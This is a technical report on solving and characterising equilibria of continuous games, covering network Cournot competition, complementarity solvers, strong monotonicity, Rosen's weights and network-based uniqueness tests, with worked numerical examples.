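When the agents are identical, there is no active set to find, but the equilibrium equations are still nonlinear. In *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (2015), people choose how precisely to report personal data to an analyst. If they are identical, there is a unique equilibrium in which everyone contributes, but it has no closed form because the cost and benefit functions are left general. Even without a formula, the paper shows that as the number of people grows, each gives less precise data but the analyst still gains.

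### Firms that sell in several markets

In Abolhassani, Bateni and colleagues (2014), *Network Cournot Competition*, firms sell the same good in several markets, and each firm has access to only some of them. Firm $i$ chooses a quantity $x_{ik}$ for each market $k$ it can reach. The price $P_k$ depends on total supply $X_k$, and the firm's cost $c_i$ depends on all its quantities together. There is one complementarity condition for each link between a firm and a market, with

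$$F_{ik}(x) = -P_k(X_k) - P_k'(X_k)\,x_{ik} + \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

Their example has two firms, A and B. Each firm's cost is half the square of its total output. At first there is one market, with price $1 - X$. Then it splits into two identical halves, each with price $1 - 2X_k$. Finally, firm B loses access to market 1.

| | One market | Two markets | B shut out of market 1 |
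|---|---|---|---|
| A's sales | 0.25 | 0.125 in each | 0.18 and 0.10 |
| B's sales | 0.25 | 0.125 in each | 0.16 in market 2 |
| Prices | 0.50 | 0.50 in each | 0.64 and 0.48 |
| A's profit | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.124 |
| B's profit | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.064 |

(The paper's figure of 0.9375 for the profits in the single market is a misprint for 0.09375.) Splitting the market changes nothing. Shutting B out of market 1 also lowers the price in market 2, because B increases its sales there by more than A reduces its own.

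In the last case, the three conditions have

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 5 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{A1} \\ x_{A2} \\ x_{B2} \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric Jacobian makes the game a potential game, as Bichler and colleagues note. For linear prices $P_k = \alpha_k - \beta_k X_k$, the common function can be written as

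$$\Phi(x) = \sum_k \left[\alpha_k X_k - \frac{\beta_k}{2}\Big(X_k^2 + \sum_i x_{ik}^2\Big)\right] - \sum_i c_i(x_i).$$

The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $x_{ik}$ is $-F_{ik}$, the slope of firm $i$'s own profit. If costs are convex, $\Phi$ is concave, so standard convex optimization can maximize it over non-negative quantities. The maximizer is the equilibrium, and it shows which firms sell in which markets. Abolhassani and colleagues give a running time cubic in the number of links.

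$\Phi$ is not the firms' total profit. In the single market, $\Phi$ peaks where each firm makes 0.25, but they would earn the most together by making 0.2 each, for a profit of 0.1 instead of 0.094.

This approach fails when prices are nonlinear. In a single market, the effect of firm 2's output on $F_1$ is $-P' - P''x_1$, while the effect of firm 1's output on $F_2$ is $-P' - P''x_2$. These differ whenever $P''$ is not zero and the firms sell different amounts. With price $1 - X^2$ and outputs of 0.2 and 0.1, the two effects are 1.0 and 0.8. The Jacobian is then not symmetric, so no function has all the firms' slopes as its derivatives. The NCP is therefore solved directly.

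Their method needs the map from quantities to negative marginal revenue, which is $F$ without the cost terms, to be monotone. That means its changes never point against the changes in quantities: their inner product is never negative. They show that this holds if

$$X_k\,|P_k''(X_k)| \le 2\,|P_k'(X_k)|$$

in every market, which is true of every decreasing concave price function that is quadratic or cubic.

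The bound of 2 covers any number of firms. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi, 2026) uses an exact version for concave prices. With $h \geq 2$ firms in a market, monotonicity holds for every division of the output if and only if the ratio $X|P''|/|P'|$ is at most $2 + 4/(h-1)$. For decreasing concave polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5, the ratio can reach 2, 4 and 6. Cubic prices therefore meet this condition for any number of firms, quartic prices for up to three firms per market, and quintic prices for up to two.

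Within these limits, Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi compute the equilibrium to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Just beyond them, even a rough approximation is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even when each firm's problem is concave and its costs are strongly convex. In the hard cases, markets are linked in a chain so that one firm strongly influences another but is only weakly influenced by it.

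When each firm's cost depends only on its total output, Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi's algorithm solves the problem for concave polynomial prices of any degree. It assigns each firm a single marginal charge per unit and adjusts the charges until each firm sells about as much as it would produce at its charge.

If production for each market has its own cost, the markets can be solved one at a time, and Abolhassani and colleagues need to guess only one number per market, its total output. This works because once the total is fixed, a firm's condition involves only its own output. At a total of $X$, each of the two identical firms from before wants to make $9 - X$ units. A guess of 5 is too low because the firms then want to make 8 in total, and a guess of 7 is too high because they want to make 4. The correct total is 6, since each firm then wants to make 3.

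The published algorithm searches in whole units, first for the total output and then for each firm's range of acceptable outputs. At a total of 6, each firm's range is 2 to 4, which gives all three whole-unit equilibria mentioned earlier.

### Pivoting, when the problem is linear

When $F(x) = Mx - a$, Lemke's algorithm can find the active set without trying every combination. It adds the same amount $z$ to every $F_i$. In a market, $z$ acts as a tax on each unit sold. The algorithm starts with a tax so high that producing nothing is an equilibrium, then follows the equilibrium as the tax changes, until the tax reaches zero.

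Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 3 and firm 2's is 1, so that $F = (2x_1 + x_2 - 7,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 9)$.

1. At $z = 9$, neither firm gains by producing.
2. As $z$ falls, firm 2 enters and makes $(9 - z)/2$ units. Firm 1 stays out as long as $F_1 + z$ is positive.
3. At $z = 5$, firm 2 makes 2 units and $F_1 + z$ reaches zero. Firm 1 enters.
4. Both now produce, with $x_1 = (5 - z)/3$ and $x_2 = 2 + x_1$.
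5. At $z = 0$, the outputs are 5/3 and 11/3, which solve the original problem.

Each change of status is called a pivot, and it swaps one equation in a linear system for another. In some problems the tax has to rise before it can fall to zero, and the algorithm allows this. Apart from ties, the path never branches or returns to an earlier combination, so the algorithm stops after finitely many pivots. If $x \cdot Mx > 0$ for every nonzero $x$, it always stops at a solution. Otherwise the last segment of the path may extend to infinity without reaching one. The number of pivots is usually modest but can grow exponentially with the number of agents in the worst case.

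### Newton's method and merit functions

When $F$ is nonlinear, the usual approach is to solve a sequence of linear complementarity problems (LCPs). At the current point $x^k$, Newton's method replaces $F$ with its linear approximation $F(x^k) + J(x^k)(x - x^k)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$. It solves the resulting LCP, moves to the solution, and repeats.

In the data-collection game with $l = (0, 0.4)$, starting from no data, the first linear problem has

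$$F \approx (1.25x_1 + 0.375x_2 - 0.5,\;\; 0.375x_1 + 1.25x_2 - 0.1).$$

The first linear problem has the solution $(0.4, 0)$, and the next two give $(0.524, 0)$ and $(0.5289, 0)$. Agent 2's amount is already zero in the first solution, and the later ones only refine agent 1's amount.

Near a solution, Newton's method typically doubles the number of correct digits at each step. From a distant starting point, however, the linear approximation can be so poor that the steps lead nowhere. Solvers therefore need a way to tell whether a step has helped. Taji and Fukushima (1994), in *Optimization Based Globally Convergent Methods for the Nonlinear Complementarity Problem*, use a merit function, a single number that is zero at solutions and positive at every other non-negative $x$:

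$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{1}{2\delta_i}\Big[F_i(x)^2 - \max\big(0,\; F_i(x) - \delta_i x_i\big)^2\Big].$$

The $\delta_i$ are positive constants. If $x_i = 0$ and $F_i \ge 0$, the two squares cancel, so an agent that meets the equilibrium condition at zero adds nothing to the merit function. With $\delta_i = 1$, the merit function in the data-collection example falls from 0.13 at the start to 0.0052 after one linear problem and 0.000008 after two.

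The modified method treats the Newton step as a direction and shortens it until the merit function falls by enough. Taji and Fukushima prove that this method reaches the solution from any starting point if $F$ is strongly monotone with constant $\mu$ and every $\delta_i$ is below $4\mu$. In the data-collection game $\mu$ is at least 0.5, so $\delta_i = 1$ is small enough. Fast final convergence also requires that no agent is at zero with $F_i$ exactly zero, since a small change could then make that agent active.

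Their simpler method moves in the direction $\max(0,\, x_i - F_i(x)/\delta_i) - x_i$, which is a projected gradient step with step size $1/\delta_i$. Learning agents would move in the same direction, but the solver uses the merit function to set how far to move along it. Agents can't do this on their own, because the merit function depends on everyone's slopes.

Minimizing a merit function can also fail to find a solution. If the Jacobian isn't positive definite, the minimization may stop at a point that no small change improves but that isn't a solution, or there may be no solution at all. Taji and Fukushima's example is a single agent with $F(x) = -x - 1$, who always gains by raising its action, so it has no equilibrium. Their merit function is smallest at $x = 0$, where it equals $1/(2\delta)$ rather than zero.

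### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods avoid choosing an active set. They keep every $x_i$ and $F_i$ positive and replace $x_iF_i = 0$ with

$$x_i F_i(x) = \rho,$$

then shrink $\rho$ towards zero. Take the earlier market in which firm 1's unit cost is 8 and the equilibrium is $(0, 4.5)$. At $\rho = 1$ the outputs are about $(0.32, 4.45)$, and at $\rho = 0.1$ about $(0.04, 4.49)$. Firm 1's output fades away without the solver ever deciding that the firm is inactive.

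Dividing the relaxed condition by $x_i$ gives $F_i(x) = \rho/x_i$, which is the equilibrium condition of a game in which each agent receives a bonus of $\rho \ln x_i$ on top of its payoff. This bonus works like the exploration bonus in Q-learning, except that the solver gradually removes it.

Abolhassani and colleagues use an interior-point method that Zhao and Han published in 1999. Its guarantee needs $F$ to be monotone and to satisfy a scaled Lipschitz condition. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries of $x$ on its diagonal. The condition requires a constant $\lambda$ such that

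$$\big\|D\,[F(x+h) - F(x) - J(x)h]\big\|_\infty \le \lambda\,\big|h \cdot J(x)h\big|$$

for every positive $x$ and every step $h$ with $\|D^{-1}h\| \le 1$, so that no action changes by more than its own size. The bracket is the error of the linear approximation that each step relies on. The condition keeps this error in proportion to $h \cdot J(x)h$, which measures how strongly $F$ pushes back against the step. Each step can then cut the remaining gap by a guaranteed fraction.

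For a linear $F$ the left side is zero, so the condition always holds. For the network game, the authors show that the left side is at most a constant times $\|h\|^2$ when the derivatives of the price and cost functions don't change too abruptly. If costs are strongly convex or marginal revenue is strongly monotone, the right side is at least another constant times $\|h\|^2$, so the condition holds for some $\lambda$. With $E$ links, the bound on the running time grows like $E^2\log(g_0/\varepsilon)$, where $g_0$ is the average of the products $x_{ik}F_{ik}$ at the start and $\varepsilon$ is the target. Since $\varepsilon$ appears only inside the logarithm, each extra digit of accuracy adds the same amount to the bound for a given network.

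Solvers are also used on problems for which no such guarantee is known. Fridovich-Keil's open-source solver takes Newton steps for a fixed $\rho$ and shortens them so that no positive variable loses more than a set fraction of its value. It shrinks $\rho$ if the steps converge, and otherwise raises $\rho$ and tries again. He compared it with PATH, the dominant solver for complementarity problems, on 1,024 random versions of the two-car lane-change game, each planned 10 time steps ahead. The new solver solved all of them, taking 0.9 milliseconds each on average, while PATH solved 996 and took 45 milliseconds.

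On random quadratic programs the two solvers were closer. The new solver solved 431 of 1,024 problems and PATH solved 437. Roughly half of the problems had no solution. The new solver took 4.7 milliseconds on average and PATH took 3.9.

A parallel version of the new solver, running on 32 CPU threads, solved the whole set of driving games in 0.44 seconds, while PATH took 46.4 seconds solving them one at a time. Most of the gain came from faster individual solves, since the new solver needed only 0.97 seconds even one at a time. A graphics card did not help with the driving games because it has to keep processing problems that are already finished, while the CPU skips them.

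Even when the solver started from a good guess, its success rate fell from 92% of games with plans of 30 time steps to 57% with plans of 50. Keeping the cars apart makes the set of allowed paths nonconvex, so convergence proofs based on monotonicity don't cover these games.

A numerical solution can still show how the equilibrium responds to small changes. If the Jacobian of the solver's equations is invertible at the solution, one more linear solve gives the derivative of the solution with respect to any parameter. In the data-collection game with $l = (0, 0.4)$, a small rise in $l_1$ lowers agent 1's amount by about 1.32 times the rise. Raising $l_1$ to 0.022 should therefore lower the amount from 0.529 to 0.5, which matches the equilibrium found earlier for those costs. Small changes in $l_2$ have no effect while agent 2 collects nothing. Once $l_2$ falls below about 0.352, agent 2 starts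 collecting and the derivatives change abruptly.

### A game that does have a formula

If $F$ is linear and the active set is known, finding the equilibrium only means solving a system of linear equations, and sometimes the answer can be written down. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, do this for language models that run social media accounts. Each of $n$ models chooses which human groups to align with by putting weights $x_i$, which sum to one, on the groups. Its payoff is

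$$u_i(x) = \beta_A\, a \cdot x_i - \beta_I\, x_i \cdot Cx_i - \beta_D \sum_{j \ne i} x_i \cdot x_j.$$

The vector $a$ holds the groups' population shares, so the first term rewards reaching many people. The matrix $C$ measures how much the groups' answers disagree, and the second term penalises inconsistency. The third term penalises resembling the other models.

If every model gives every group a positive weight, all of a model's marginal payoffs must equal the same number $c$. Apart from a few exceptional values of the coefficients, the solution is the same for every model:

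$$x_i = \big(2\beta_I C + (n-1)\beta_D I\big)^{-1}(\beta_A a - c\mathbf{1}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $c$ makes the weights sum to one. The derivation leaves out the condition that weights can't be negative, so the formula gives an equilibrium only when every weight comes out positive.

Suppose there are two models and two groups with population shares 0.7 and 0.3, and let $\beta_D = 1$. The inconsistency penalty drops out because, with two groups, it is the same for every mixture. The formula then puts a weight of $0.5 + 0.2\beta_A$ on the larger group. At $\beta_A = 1$ the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but at $\beta_A = 3$ they are 1.1 and $-0.1$, which is impossible. In the true equilibrium at $\beta_A = 3$, both models put all their weight on the larger group. Its marginal payoff is $2.1 - 1 = 1.1$, compared with 0.9 for the smaller group, so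 neither model gains by switching. Agent 2 is in the same situation in the data-collection game.

Even where the formula works, there may be other equilibria. At $\beta_A = 1$, one model could serve only the larger group and the other only the smaller one, and neither would gain by changing.

Wang and colleagues use the formula to study when groups lose nearly all representation. They fine-tuned open models on text labelled by personality trait and computed the weights over a grid of values for the $\beta$ coefficients. They call a group excluded if its weight is below 0.05. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, exclusion occurred in 0.5% of the grid, compared with 4.5% for its reasoning version. They conclude that reasoning models make exclusion worse, and that rewarding diversity largely prevents it.

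The comparison leaves out the settings where the formula fails. The paper's figures imply that no equilibrium with all weights positive exists in about 55% of the grid for the ordinary model, but in only 10% for the reasoning model. The authors say that exclusion is inevitable in those settings, and counting them would reverse the ranking. The finding holds up better for the three larger models, where the formula fails in 7% to 9% of the grid.

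The paper proposes a numerical method for finding equilibria in which some weights may be zero. It adds an exploration bonus to each payoff and minimises a merit function built from the models' slopes. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the solution approaches such an equilibrium.

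## What strong monotonicity is, and why it gives one equilibrium

The game between two language models has several equilibria, while the data-collection game has only one. With two groups to choose from, a model's payoff is linear in its own weights, so it has no diminishing returns and its incentives change only when the other model's weights change. In the data-collection game, each agent has diminishing returns that outweigh the effect of the other agent's data. Strong monotonicity generalizes this comparison between an agent's own diminishing returns and the effect of the other agents.

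### Three versions of the condition

Take any two different lists of actions, $x$ and $y$. The game map $F$ is **monotone** if

$$\big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \ge 0,$$

**strictly monotone** if the left side is always positive, and **strongly monotone** with constant $\mu > 0$ if

$$\big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \ge \mu\,\|x - y\|^2.$$

With a single agent, $F$ is the negative of the marginal payoff. It is monotone exactly when the payoff is concave, and strongly monotone when the marginal payoff falls by at least $\mu$ for each unit the agent adds.

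With several agents, the condition concerns a total over all of them. Let $d = x - y$. For the two identical firms, $F$ changes by $(2d_1 + d_2,\; d_1 + 2d_2)$, and the inner product with $d$ is

$$2d_1^2 + 2d_1d_2 + 2d_2^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + (d_1 + d_2)^2.$$

This is at least $\|d\|^2$, so $\mu = 1$. One firm can still be pushed further from where it started. Suppose firm 1 adds 1 unit and firm 2 cuts 3. Then $F_1$ falls by 1, which gives firm 1 more reason to expand than before, while $F_2$ falls by 5, which pushes firm 2 back toward its original output. Multiplying each firm's change in output by its change in $F_i$ gives $-1$ and 15, which sum to 14, more than the required $\mu\|d\|^2 = 10$.

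Roughly, then, each agent's own diminishing returns must outweigh the part of the others' combined effect that reinforces a change. With $n$ identical firms the inner product is $\sum_i d_i^2 + (\sum_i d_i)^2$, so $\mu$ is still 1. With ten firms, the effects of a firm's nine rivals on its slope add up to 9, against 2 for its own output. Strong monotonicity still holds because when all the firms expand, each one's expansion gives the others more reason to cut back.

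If the agents encourage each other instead, the game with the same numbers has no equilibrium. Let three agents have $F_i = 2x_i - x_j - x_k - 1$. Each payoff is concave in the agent's own action, but the three entries of $F$ always add up to $-3$. At least one entry is therefore always negative, and that agent gains by raising its action.

Every monotone game is concave, because the monotonicity condition also applies when $x$ and $y$ differ only in one agent's action. The three-agent game shows that concave games need not be monotone.

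Plain monotonicity allows many equilibria. Suppose two neighbours share a good and each wants one unit in total, so that $F_1 = F_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The inner product is $(d_1 + d_2)^2$, which is zero when one neighbour provides more and the other provides less by the same amount. Every split of the one unit is an equilibrium.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Suppose $x$ and $y$ both solve the NCP. For each agent, $x_iF_i(x)$ and $y_iF_i(y)$ are zero, so

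$$\big(F_i(x) - F_i(y)\big)(x_i - y_i) = -x_iF_i(y) - y_iF_i(x) \le 0,$$

since all the quantities on the right are non-negative apart from the minus signs. Adding up over the agents gives $(F(x) - F(y))\cdot(x - y) \le 0$. If $F$ is strictly monotone, this is possible only if $x = y$. For other convex sets of actions, putting $y$ into the variational inequality for $x$ and $x$ into the one for $y$, and adding the two, gives the same result.

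This proof shows that there is at most one equilibrium, but there may be none. Consider a single agent with payoff $1 - e^{-x}$. Then $F(x) = -e^{-x}$, which increases with $x$, so $F$ is strictly monotone. But $F$ is negative for every $x$, so the agent always gains by raising its action and has no best action.

Strong monotonicity rules this out. With one agent, $F$ must rise by at least $\mu$ per unit, so it reaches zero by the time $x = |F(0)|/\mu$. With several agents, comparing $x$ with the list of zeros gives

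$$F(x)\cdot x \;\ge\; F(0)\cdot x + \mu\|x\|^2 \;\ge\; \|x\|\big(\mu\|x\| - \|F(0)\|\big),$$

so $F(x)\cdot x$ is positive whenever $\|x\| > \|F(0)\|/\mu$. Now cap every action at some $b$ larger than $\|F(0)\|/\mu$. The capped game has an equilibrium $x$ by Brouwer's theorem. Its variational inequality, with the list of zeros as the alternative, gives $F(x)\cdot x \le 0$. Hence $\|x\| \le \|F(0)\|/\mu < b$, and no action is at its cap. Removing the caps therefore gives no agent a new small change to try, and $x$ is an equilibrium of the original game.

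Strict monotonicity guarantees exactly one solution when action sets are closed, convex and bounded, but the example above shows that this can fail when actions are unbounded. A lemma in Bichler and colleagues' survey states the guarantee for any closed convex set, which is too broad, although the survey's definition of a continuous game assumes bounded action sets. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses strong monotonicity instead of strict monotonicity because actions in many economic models have no upper limit.

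### How far the equilibrium can move

The constant $\mu$ also limits how much the equilibrium shifts when incentives change. Let $x$ be the equilibrium for $F$, let $y$ be an equilibrium for some other map $G$, and suppose that $\|F(y) - G(y)\| \le e$. The two variational inequalities are $F(x)\cdot(y - x) \ge 0$ and $G(y)\cdot(x - y) \ge 0$. Adding them gives $F(x)\cdot(x-y) \le G(y)\cdot(x-y)$. Subtracting $F(y)\cdot(x-y)$ from both sides,

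$$\mu\|x - y\|^2 \le \big(F(x) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \le \big(G(y) - F(y)\big)\cdot(x - y) \le e\,\|x - y\|,$$

and therefore $\|x - y\| \le e/\mu$. Only $F$ has to be strongly monotone.

In the two-firm market, the equilibrium can move as far as the bound allows. If firm 1's unit cost rises by 0.1 and firm 2's falls by 0.1, the outputs become 2.9 and 3.1, so the equilibrium moves as far as the incentives did. If both costs rise by 0.1, each output falls by only 0.033. In the data-collection game, where $\mu$ is 0.5, raising $l_1$ from 0 to 0.022 can move the equilibrium by at most 0.044. The earlier calculation gave a move of 0.029.

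The bound also applies to learners that misestimate their own slopes. If the vector of their errors is never longer than $e$, any point where their play stops changing is within $e/\mu$ of the true equilibrium.

Strict monotonicity gives no such bound. A single agent with $F(x) = x^3$ has its equilibrium at zero. Shifting $F$ down by 0.001 moves the equilibrium to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the shift. Melo (2018) points out in *A Variational Approach to Network Games* that strict and strong monotonicity are equivalent when $F$ is linear.

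Parise and Ozdaglar prove similar bounds for games on networks, where $G$ is now the matrix of influences between agents. If actions are bounded and $G$ changes to $G'$, the equilibrium moves by at most a constant times $\|G - G'\|$. This bounds the effect on the equilibrium of errors in measuring the network.

### Rosen's weights

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved uniqueness under a more flexible condition, which he called diagonal strict concavity. It asks only that there be positive weights $r_i$, one per agent, such that

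$$\sum_i r_i\big(F_i(x) - F_i(y)\big)(x_i - y_i) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ne y.$$

The uniqueness proof still works. At two equilibria every agent's own product is zero or negative, so no positive weights can make the sum positive. (Rosen assumed bounded actions, which takes care of existence.)

Weighting an agent is the same as rescaling its payoff. An agent that counts its profit in cents instead of euros makes the same choices, but its $F_i$ becomes 100 times as large. Rescaling doesn't change the equilibria, but it can change whether strong monotonicity holds.

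The weights matter when influence runs mostly one way. Suppose agent 2 affects agent 1 but not the reverse:

$$F_1 = x_1 + 3x_2 - a_1, \qquad F_2 = x_2 - a_2.$$

Agent 2 ignores agent 1 and chooses $a_2$ (if that is positive). Agent 1 then has one best reply, so there is one equilibrium. But the inner product is $d_1^2 + 3d_1d_2 + d_2^2$, which equals $-1$ at $d = (1, -1)$, so the game is not monotone. Giving agent 2 a weight of 4 changes the expression to $d_1^2 + 3d_1d_2 + 4d_2^2 = (d_1 + 1.5d_2)^2 + 1.75d_2^2$, which is positive for every nonzero $d$.

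Rosen's paper also covers agents with shared limits. According to the encyclopedia article *Concave game*, his condition then gives one equilibrium for each choice of weights, and the weights set the ratio between the prices that agents face for the shared limit. In the earlier market with a total quota of 4, a common price for the quota led to an even split. If firm 1's price is instead twice firm 2's, the prices are 4 and 2, and the firms make 1 and 3 units.

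Melo objects that the weights are unknown and must be found for each application. For a linear $F$, finding them is a convex problem that standard software can solve, but in general it is an obstacle. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition to further concave games.

### Checking the condition with the Jacobian

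Comparing all pairs $x$ and $y$ directly is impractical, but the Jacobian $J$ makes it unnecessary. The difference $F(x) - F(y)$ is the average of $J\,d$ along the straight line from $y$ to $x$. So $(F(x) - F(y))\cdot d$ is the average of $d \cdot Jd$, which depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian,

$$S = \tfrac12\big(J + J^\top\big),$$

because $d\cdot Jd$ and $d\cdot J^\top d$ are the same number. And $d \cdot Sd$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ times $\|d\|^2$. If that eigenvalue is at least $\mu$ at every allowed $x$, the game is strongly monotone with constant $\mu$. The converse also holds. For a potential game $J$ is already symmetric, and the condition means that the common function all agents climb is strongly concave.

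In the data-collection game, let $s_1 = 1 + x_1 + x_2/2$ and $s_2 = 1 + x_2 + x_1/2$ be the two agents' effective units of data, and let $p = \tfrac34 s_1^{-5/2}$ and $q = \tfrac34 s_2^{-5/2}$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + p & \tfrac{p}{2} \\ \tfrac{q}{2} & \tfrac12 + q \end{pmatrix},$$

and the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is

$$\frac12 + \frac{p+q}{2} - \sqrt{\Big(\frac{p-q}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{p+q}{4}\Big)^2}.$$

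Both $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 0.75. These ranges alone give $\mu \ge 0.455$, with the worst case at $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0$. The bound improves because neither agent can have more than twice the other's effective data, so $p$ and $q$ never differ by more than a factor of $2^{5/2} \approx 5.7$. The terms after the $\tfrac12$ have a negative sum only if that factor exceeds 13.9. So $\mu = 0.5$, which comes entirely from the rising marginal cost of collecting data.

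The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast $F$ can change: $\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$. Here every entry of $J$ is largest when nobody collects anything, at 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.375 off it, so $L = 1.625$.

With many agents, a quicker test is to compare each diagonal entry with the others. By Gershgorin's theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is at least the smallest value over the agents of

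$$J_{ii} - \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\big(|J_{ij}| + |J_{ji}|\big).$$

The row entries $J_{ij}$ measure how much others affect agent $i$, and the column entries $J_{ji}$ measure how much agent $i$ affects others. For the data-collection game, the test guarantees only $\mu \ge 0.31$, because it ignores the signs and the connection between $p$ and $q$.

Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, apply this kind of dominance to a company that prices each product independently to maximise that product's revenue. Demand is linear, products may be substitutes or complements, and their effects on each other may be asymmetric. Suppose that in every row and column of the demand matrix, the cross-price effects add up to at most a share $m < 1$ of the product's own-price effect. A product's price affects its revenue both directly and through demand, so the own-price effect counts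 twice, and the Gershgorin test gives $\mu \ge (2 - m)$ times the smallest own-price effect. Chen and colleagues also show that total revenue at the one equilibrium is at least $4(1-m)/(2-m)^2$ of what joint pricing would earn, or 89% for $m = 0.5$.

### Networks of agents

Often each agent responds to a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions, $\sum_j G_{ij}x_j$, where $G_{ij} \ge 0$ measures how strongly agent $j$ influences agent $i$. Let $c$ be the smallest own effect $\partial F_i/\partial x_i$ in the game, and let $k$ be the largest effect, in absolute value, of a neighbour sum on $F_i$. Parise and Ozdaglar study tests of the form

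$$c - k\,w(G) > 0,$$

where $w(G)$ is one number that summarises the network. The table gives three choices, with their values for $n$ agents who all influence each other equally, and for a network in which one leader influences everyone and nobody influences the leader.

| $w(G)$ | All linked | One leader | What passing the test guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of $G$ | $n - 1$ | $\sqrt{n-1}$ | Strong monotonicity |
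| Largest row sum | $n - 1$ | 1 | One equilibrium |
| Size of the lowest eigenvalue | 1 | Needs a symmetric $G$ | Strong monotonicity, if agents are substitutes with equal weights |

Agents are substitutes when a higher action by one reduces the others' incentive to act, as in the market for output. The identical firms have $c = 2$ and $k = 1$. The spectral norm test passes with two firms but fails with three or more. The lowest-eigenvalue test gives the exact answer, $\mu = 2 - 1 = 1$, for any number of firms. The spectral norm test fails because it ignores the sign of the interaction, and that sign keeps the game stable when agents are substitutes.

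The lowest eigenvalue measures how strongly changes among substitutes can reinforce themselves. This happens when linked agents move in opposite directions, since one agent's cut encourages its neighbour to expand. If the network splits into two groups with links only between them, one group can expand while the other contracts. The lowest eigenvalue is then as large in size as the spectral norm, and the test offers no advantage over one based on that norm. In a fully linked network of three or more agents, linked agents cannot all move in opposite directions, and the eigenvalue is only $-1$.

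Melo derives the lowest-eigenvalue condition for substitutes with general nonlinear payoffs, and gives the constant as $\mu = c - k|\lambda_{\min}(G)|$. He also applies it to agents with different sensitivities, but Parise and Ozdaglar give a counterexample to that step. We can build another with ten fully linked agents and $F_i = x_i + k_i\sum_{j \ne i}x_j - a_i$, where $k_1 = 0.9$ and the other nine have $k_i = 0.01$. Melo's formula gives $\mu = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, but the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about $-0.33$, so the game is not even monotone.

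Rosen's weights show that this example still has one equilibrium, as Melo concludes. If each agent has weight $r_i = 1/k_i$, the weighted Jacobian has $1/k_i$ on the diagonal and the entries of the symmetric matrix $G$ off the diagonal, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least $1/0.9 - 1 \approx 0.11$. Parise and Ozdaglar also prove uniqueness for nonlinear games of substitutes with unequal sensitivities, using a property related to P-matrices that is weaker than strong monotonicity.

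The row-sum test covers networks with dominant agents. In Parise and Ozdaglar's example, one leader influences each of five followers with strength 0.9, and each agent's own effect is 1. The smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about $-0.006$, so strong monotonicity just fails, but the row-sum test still guarantees one equilibrium because $1 - 0.9 \times 1 > 0$.

*Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (Bracale and Michailidis, 2026) compares two tests for consumers whose purchases may encourage or discourage one another's. The first requires $S$ to have only positive eigenvalues after each consumer's own effect is replaced with its smallest possible value. The second divides the size of each influence by the smallest own effect of the consumer it acts on, and requires all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to be below 1 in size. Neither test implies the other. With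 $n$ identical firms, the first test always passes, but the second fails for three or more firms because the largest eigenvalue is $(n-1)/2$. With one-way influence, as in the two-agent example with strength 3, the second test passes however strong the influence, but the first fails once the strength reaches 2. The two tests agree when all influences are symmetric and encouraging.

### Polynomial payoffs

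If payoffs are quadratic, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so one eigenvalue calculation shows whether the game is strongly monotone. Otherwise the condition must hold at every allowed list of actions. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, study games with polynomial payoffs, where an agent's action may consist of many numbers. They prove that if even one payoff has degree 3 or more in its agent's own action, deciding whether the game is monotone is strongly NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every such game, even if all the coefficients are small whole numbers.

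Leon and colleagues therefore look for certificates. In this report's sign convention, the best possible $\mu$ is the smallest value of $y \cdot J(x)y$ over all allowed $x$ and all $y$ of length 1. This expression is a polynomial in $x$ and $y$. If we can subtract a number $m$ from it and write the result as a sum of squared polynomials, plus other sums of squares multiplied by functions that are non-negative on the allowed set, then the expression is never below $m$ on that set, so $m$ is a lower bound on the best possible $\mu$. For a fixed degree of the polynomials, a semidefinite program finds the largest such $m$ in polynomial time. Raising the degree gives a hierarchy of bounds that never get worse and that converge to the best possible $\mu$.

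If the eigenvalues of $S$ are positive everywhere on the bounded action set, some finite level of the hierarchy proves it. Leon and colleagues also show that all monotone polynomial games are of this kind except for a set of measure zero. But the level needed may be too high to compute.

Their simplest example is a driver who passes two exits and can't tell them apart. Taking the first exit gives a payoff of 0, taking the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. If the driver continues with probability $x$ at each exit, the expected payoff is $4x - 3x^2$. So $F(x) = 6x - 4$ and $\mu = 6$, which is the value the second level of the hierarchy gives.

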